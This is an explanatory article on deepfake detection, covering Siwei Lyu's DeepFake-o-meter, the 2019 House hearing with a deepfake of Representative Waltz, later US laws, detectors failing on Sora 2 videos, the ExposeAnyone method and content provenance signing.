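In his 2026 University at Buffalo article, Lyu described the DeepFake-o-meter as the only free, open-source site at the time where ordinary people could check files. His group's 2024 paper doesn't support that claim. Its comparison table lists Deepware, WeVerify and TrueMedia as both open and free, though TrueMedia required an application. The paper's introduction is inconsistent with the table, as it names Deepware and WeVerify as examples of mostly commercial tools with closed-source detectors.

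Rettinger and colleagues could still test WeVerify in 2026, in a browser plug-in called InVID & WeVerify. It works quite differently from the DeepFake-o-meter. It produces visual maps of possible tampering that the user has to interpret, and doesn't give a verdict on whether an image is fake. Deepware gives scores, but only for video.

TrueMedia was the closest equivalent, with several detectors for images, video and audio. The nonprofit analyzed more than 60,000 files in less than a year, then announced in *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025) that access would end after 13 January. Its founder, Oren Etzioni, told GeekWire that the high cost of running the service contributed to the decision. Two weeks later TrueMedia released its detectors and web application for anyone to reuse, as *Open source release* (2025) announced.

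Georgetown University has since taken over the project. TrueMedia is free and open source, but its *How It Works* describes a closed beta with a waiting list, so an ordinary user can't sign up and test a file immediately. The beta covers images, audio and written claims but not video. Lyu's claim would be easier to defend if he limited it to free, open-source sites where anyone can run several research detectors on images, video and audio.

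## Testimony to Congress and the contest between generators and detectors

On 26 September 2019, a subcommittee of the House science committee held a hearing on online impostors and disinformation. Its chair, Mikie Sherrill, introduced a deepfake of Representative Michael Waltz made by Lyu's team. She presented it as a recorded statement and said Waltz couldn't attend, although he was in the room. In the video, the fake Waltz warned about deepfakes, praised Sherrill and ended with "go Navy, beat Army", although the real Waltz was an Army Green Beret.

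### The fake Waltz

The performer was another congressman, Don Beyer, whose staff had supplied a video of him speaking. Lyu told the members that his software extracted Beyer's facial expressions and generated Waltz with the same expressions. Waltz had agreed to the demonstration, but his office provided no footage, so the team searched the internet for about 30 minutes and found one suitable YouTube video, a minute long. Training and production took about eight hours on roughly $3,000 of hardware, and ran automatically once the team had set a few parameters.

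The video imitated Waltz's face but used Beyer's own unaltered voice. Nobody counted how many viewers it fooled, though Beyer was sure it had fooled "a couple of people".

The software used a variational autoencoder, a relative of the network behind ordinary face swaps. Lyu pointed out that it didn't use a GAN, the type of network then most associated with deepfakes. This was useful for legislators to know, because a law written only around GANs would not have covered the video they had just watched.

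### What Lyu asked for

DARPA was funding most research on combating deepfakes, and Lyu wanted more civilian money for it. In his written testimony, he partly blamed the structure of the National Science Foundation, whose directorates (the large divisions that award its grants) were poorly equipped for technologies that cut across several fields. He proposed an Emerging Technologies Directorate to house such work until it had a permanent home. In his spoken statement he asked only for a new "program", and his own laboratory stood to gain from either proposal.

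He also wanted stricter rules for researchers. Computer scientists often post their code publicly for reuse, and Lyu thought this had contributed to the deepfake problem. His own team kept the software behind the Waltz video private. He suggested that NSF review the ethics of proposed research on dual-use technology, which has both helpful and harmful uses, and impose mandatory controls on its release. He also suggested that NSF require ethics training as a condition of funding for AI research. But NSF's rules would bind only the people it funds, and anyone could already download several face-swap programs for free.

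Another proposal was to protect photos and videos by adding tiny changes, called adversarial noise, before uploading them. People can't see the noise, but it disrupts the software that finds faces, so a forger can't prepare training images automatically. Lyu calculated that the forger would instead have to mark the face by hand in 1,500 frames for each minute of video, at 25 frames a second. That isn't much of a barrier, because at two seconds a frame the work would take 50 minutes, and the Waltz fake needed only one minute of footage of him. Noise also can't protect pictures that are already online.

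Lyu advised Congress to write laws that "cover the act instead of the tool". A ban on the software would also have stopped people from using it to reduce film-making costs, help translate videos into other languages, or hide a whistleblower's face while keeping the expressions.

### Farid on cameras and platforms

Hany Farid, then a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, testified after Lyu, his former doctoral student. Like Lyu, he called for more research money and more care in releasing code, but he put more weight on two measures missing from Lyu's statement.

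One proposal was to sign media at capture. Special camera software computes a digital signature when it records a photo or video, and anyone can later check whether the file still matches. This method verifies authentic files, so it doesn't depend on spotting flaws in fakes. Farid said signatures could work for billions of uploads a day, and that no universal forensic method could. One reason is false positives, since a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of a billion genuine uploads would raise 10 million false alarms. The drawback of signatures is that people have to use the special software, and social media companies have to check the signatures and label the files.

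Farid also wanted more pressure on those companies, because better detectors are useless if platforms won't act on the results. Facebook had recently left up an altered video of House Speaker Nancy Pelosi that, according to Farid, everyone knew was fake. He suggested using PhotoDNA, a system he had developed with Microsoft to find known images of child sexual abuse. It extracts a signature from a known image and uses it to recognize further copies. It could stop a deepfake from spreading again, but only after someone had identified the first copy.

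Sherrill asked how likely a convincing deepfake of a candidate was in the 2020 election cycle, on a scale of 1 to 10. Farid answered five, and Lyu gave no number but called it "substantial". Farid thought politicians would probably start dismissing real recordings as deepfakes first. Detectors don't help much with that, because a low score doesn't prove a recording is real. A valid signature from a camera is much better evidence.

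### Laws passed since the hearing

The full science committee approved H.R. 4355, a bill on deepfake research, the day before the hearing, so Lyu's testimony can't explain that vote. Several later laws resemble his proposals, but this doesn't show that he influenced them.

A Senate version of the bill became law in December 2020 as the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act. It directs NSF to support research on manipulated and synthesized media, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support work on measurements and standards. The act also covers technologies besides GANs that synthesize or manipulate content, which matters more now than in 2020 because diffusion models have replaced GANs in most leading image and video generators.

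NSF launched a Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships in March 2022, and the CHIPS and Science Act gave it a legal basis that August. The directorate is only partly what Lyu had asked for. He had wanted a place for subjects that didn't fit elsewhere, including deepfake forensics, but its main purpose is to turn research into practical technology in fields such as AI, semiconductors and biotechnology.

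The CHIPS and Science Act also directs NSF to give more attention to ethical and societal considerations in the research it funds, and it extended required training in responsible research to faculty and other senior staff. A 2007 law had already required universities to train NSF-funded students and postdocs, so part of Lyu's proposal was in force before he made it. None of these laws imposed the mandatory controls he wanted on releasing dual-use code.

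The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 comes closest to his advice about acts and tools. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI or other technology. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Because the law covers both real and fake images, a victim doesn't need a detector to prove whether an image is real. It applies only to intimate images, so it doesn't address political deepfakes or fraud.

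### Is there a way out of the contest?

Beyer asked at the hearing whether researchers could escape the cat-and-mouse game with forgers. Lyu was pessimistic and said they were "dealing with a moving target", because adversaries would always try to improve their software to beat each new detector. Deepfakes had begun to blink within months of his 2018 paper, for instance. Forgers can also evade a detector by altering a finished fake until the detector's score falls.

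There is strong evidence that detectors go out of date. Lyu acknowledged in his written testimony that nobody had yet tested the best detectors on real-life deepfakes. The same month, his group released Celeb-DF, whose better-made face swaps defeated the existing detectors, although these fakes were still made in a laboratory.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated online. The material came from social media and from users of TrueMedia, a detection site that later closed. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier test collections. Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, but neither group matched human forensic analysts. The gains from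 retraining may last only until generators change again.

The most striking failure was on Sora 2 videos. *ExposeAnyone* (Shiohara, Yamasaki and Golyanik, 2026) tested 23 existing methods on them, and 12 had an AUC below 0.5. This is the Max Planck study that 刘 reported on, although two of its three authors are at the University of Tokyo. The table compares some of those methods with the researchers' own on Sora 2 videos and four older collections.

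| Detector | Average AUC on older collections | Average AUC on Sora 2 videos |
|---|---|---|
| AltFreezing | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| FTCN | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| SBI | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| LipFD | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| DIRE | not tested | 0.37 |
| Effort | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| ID-Reveal | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| ExposeAnyone | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The DeepFake-o-meter has offered all of the first five methods, though its versions may differ from those in the study. None of the five did better than guessing on the Sora 2 videos. AltFreezing would tend to mislead a reporter, because its 0.27 means that it usually gave a real clip a higher fake score than a Sora clip.

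### A detector trained without fakes

ExposeAnyone did much better than the others because it checks whether the person in a video moves their face the way they normally do when speaking, rather than looking for flaws left by a generator.

1. The researchers pretrain a model to predict facial movements from speech, using 53 numbers to describe the expression and jaw position in each frame. It never sees a fake.
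2. They adapt the model to one person, using real videos of that person. With eight short videos, this takes less than 15 minutes.
3. For a suspect video, the program measures the facial movements and adds random noise to them. The model then tries to work out what noise was added, once with the personal adaptation and once without.
4. The program divides the error with the adaptation by the error without it. A higher result is more suspicious.

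For example, if the errors are 0.8 with the adaptation and 1.0 without, the score is 0.8, because adapting the model to how this person talks reduced its error. If the errors are 1.05 and 1.0, the score is 1.05, which suggests an impostor. Dividing is necessary because some speech is harder to predict no matter who is talking.

Liu reported that the method caught nearly 95% of the Sora 2 fakes, but the paper's figure is an average AUC of 0.944. Shiohara and colleagues did not report what share of those fakes the method would catch at a particular threshold. They did set thresholds for a Korean collection of older fakes, where it classified 86% to 91% of clips correctly.

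The Sora 2 test was also very small, covering only three people: the YouTuber iJustine, the investor Mark Cuban and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. It used 12 real and 12 fake clips of each person, and the real clips came from only four videos per person. The AUC was 1.00 for Altman, 0.99 for iJustine and 0.85 for Cuban. These results are promising evidence that the approach works on a new kind of generator, but the sample is too small to establish an error rate.

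The study therefore only partly supports Lyu's pessimism. Detectors trained on older fakes failed on Sora 2, as he would have expected, but a method that had not been trained on fakes succeeded. Comparing a suspect video with real footage probably helps, since ID-Reveal, the best of the existing methods, also does this. But it isn't enough, because POI-Forensics makes the same kind of comparison and reached only 0.53.

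Such a detector needs trustworthy videos of the person, which are easy to find for a politician but not for a stranger on a dating site. Lyu expects generators to capture how a particular person moves and speaks, as well as how they look. A generator that did this well would remove the difference that ExposeAnyone measures.

### Provenance and the doubts of 2026

In 2026, Lyu predicted that the main defense against deepfakes would shift away from human judgment. He wrote that deepfakes could already fool ordinary viewers in low-resolution video calls and on social media, and that a few seconds of audio were enough to make a convincing voice clone. He wanted protection to rely on forensic tools such as the DeepFake-o-meter and on provenance, meaning signed records of where a file came from and how it was edited. This brought him closer to Farid's position in 2019, when Lyu's own statement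 hadn't mentioned signing.

Lyu recommended the specifications of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Under these specifications, a camera or editing program computes a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if the content does. It then signs the fingerprint and any record of edits with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

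A signature doesn't prove that the scene was genuine, since somebody could point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake. A missing signature proves very little while most cameras don't sign their files and platforms can strip the records from uploads. Provenance is most useful to somebody who wants to prove that their own recording is authentic, and much less useful for an anonymous clip.

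Speed will also be a problem for forensic tools if Lyu is right that scammers will soon use entirely synthetic people in live video calls. ExposeAnyone needs about 46 seconds to process an eight-second clip on a powerful graphics card, and the DeepFake-o-meter's video detectors took 90 seconds on average in 2024, so neither could warn someone during a conversation.

Farid, now at Dartmouth, has similar doubts. WBUR's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* reported in July 2026 that he no longer trusts human eyes, including his own, to verify images or video. He had recently been failing his own tests, according to a June New York Times profile quoted by intercst in an investment forum post, *World's Top Deepfake Expert No Longer Trusts His Own Eyes*. Lyu runs the DeepFake-o-meter, and Farid co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection. Both men therefore have a stake in persuading people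 that they need tools, though an expert has little to gain from admitting that he fails his own tests.

Farid also has doubts about the detection tools. Kupferschmidt (2026) reported in *Deepfakes are everywhere. The godfather of digital forensics is fighting back* that better fakes increasingly challenge his usual methods, which include checking whether shadows, reflections and physical movements are consistent. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reported that deepfakes are now evading some of the tools he created.
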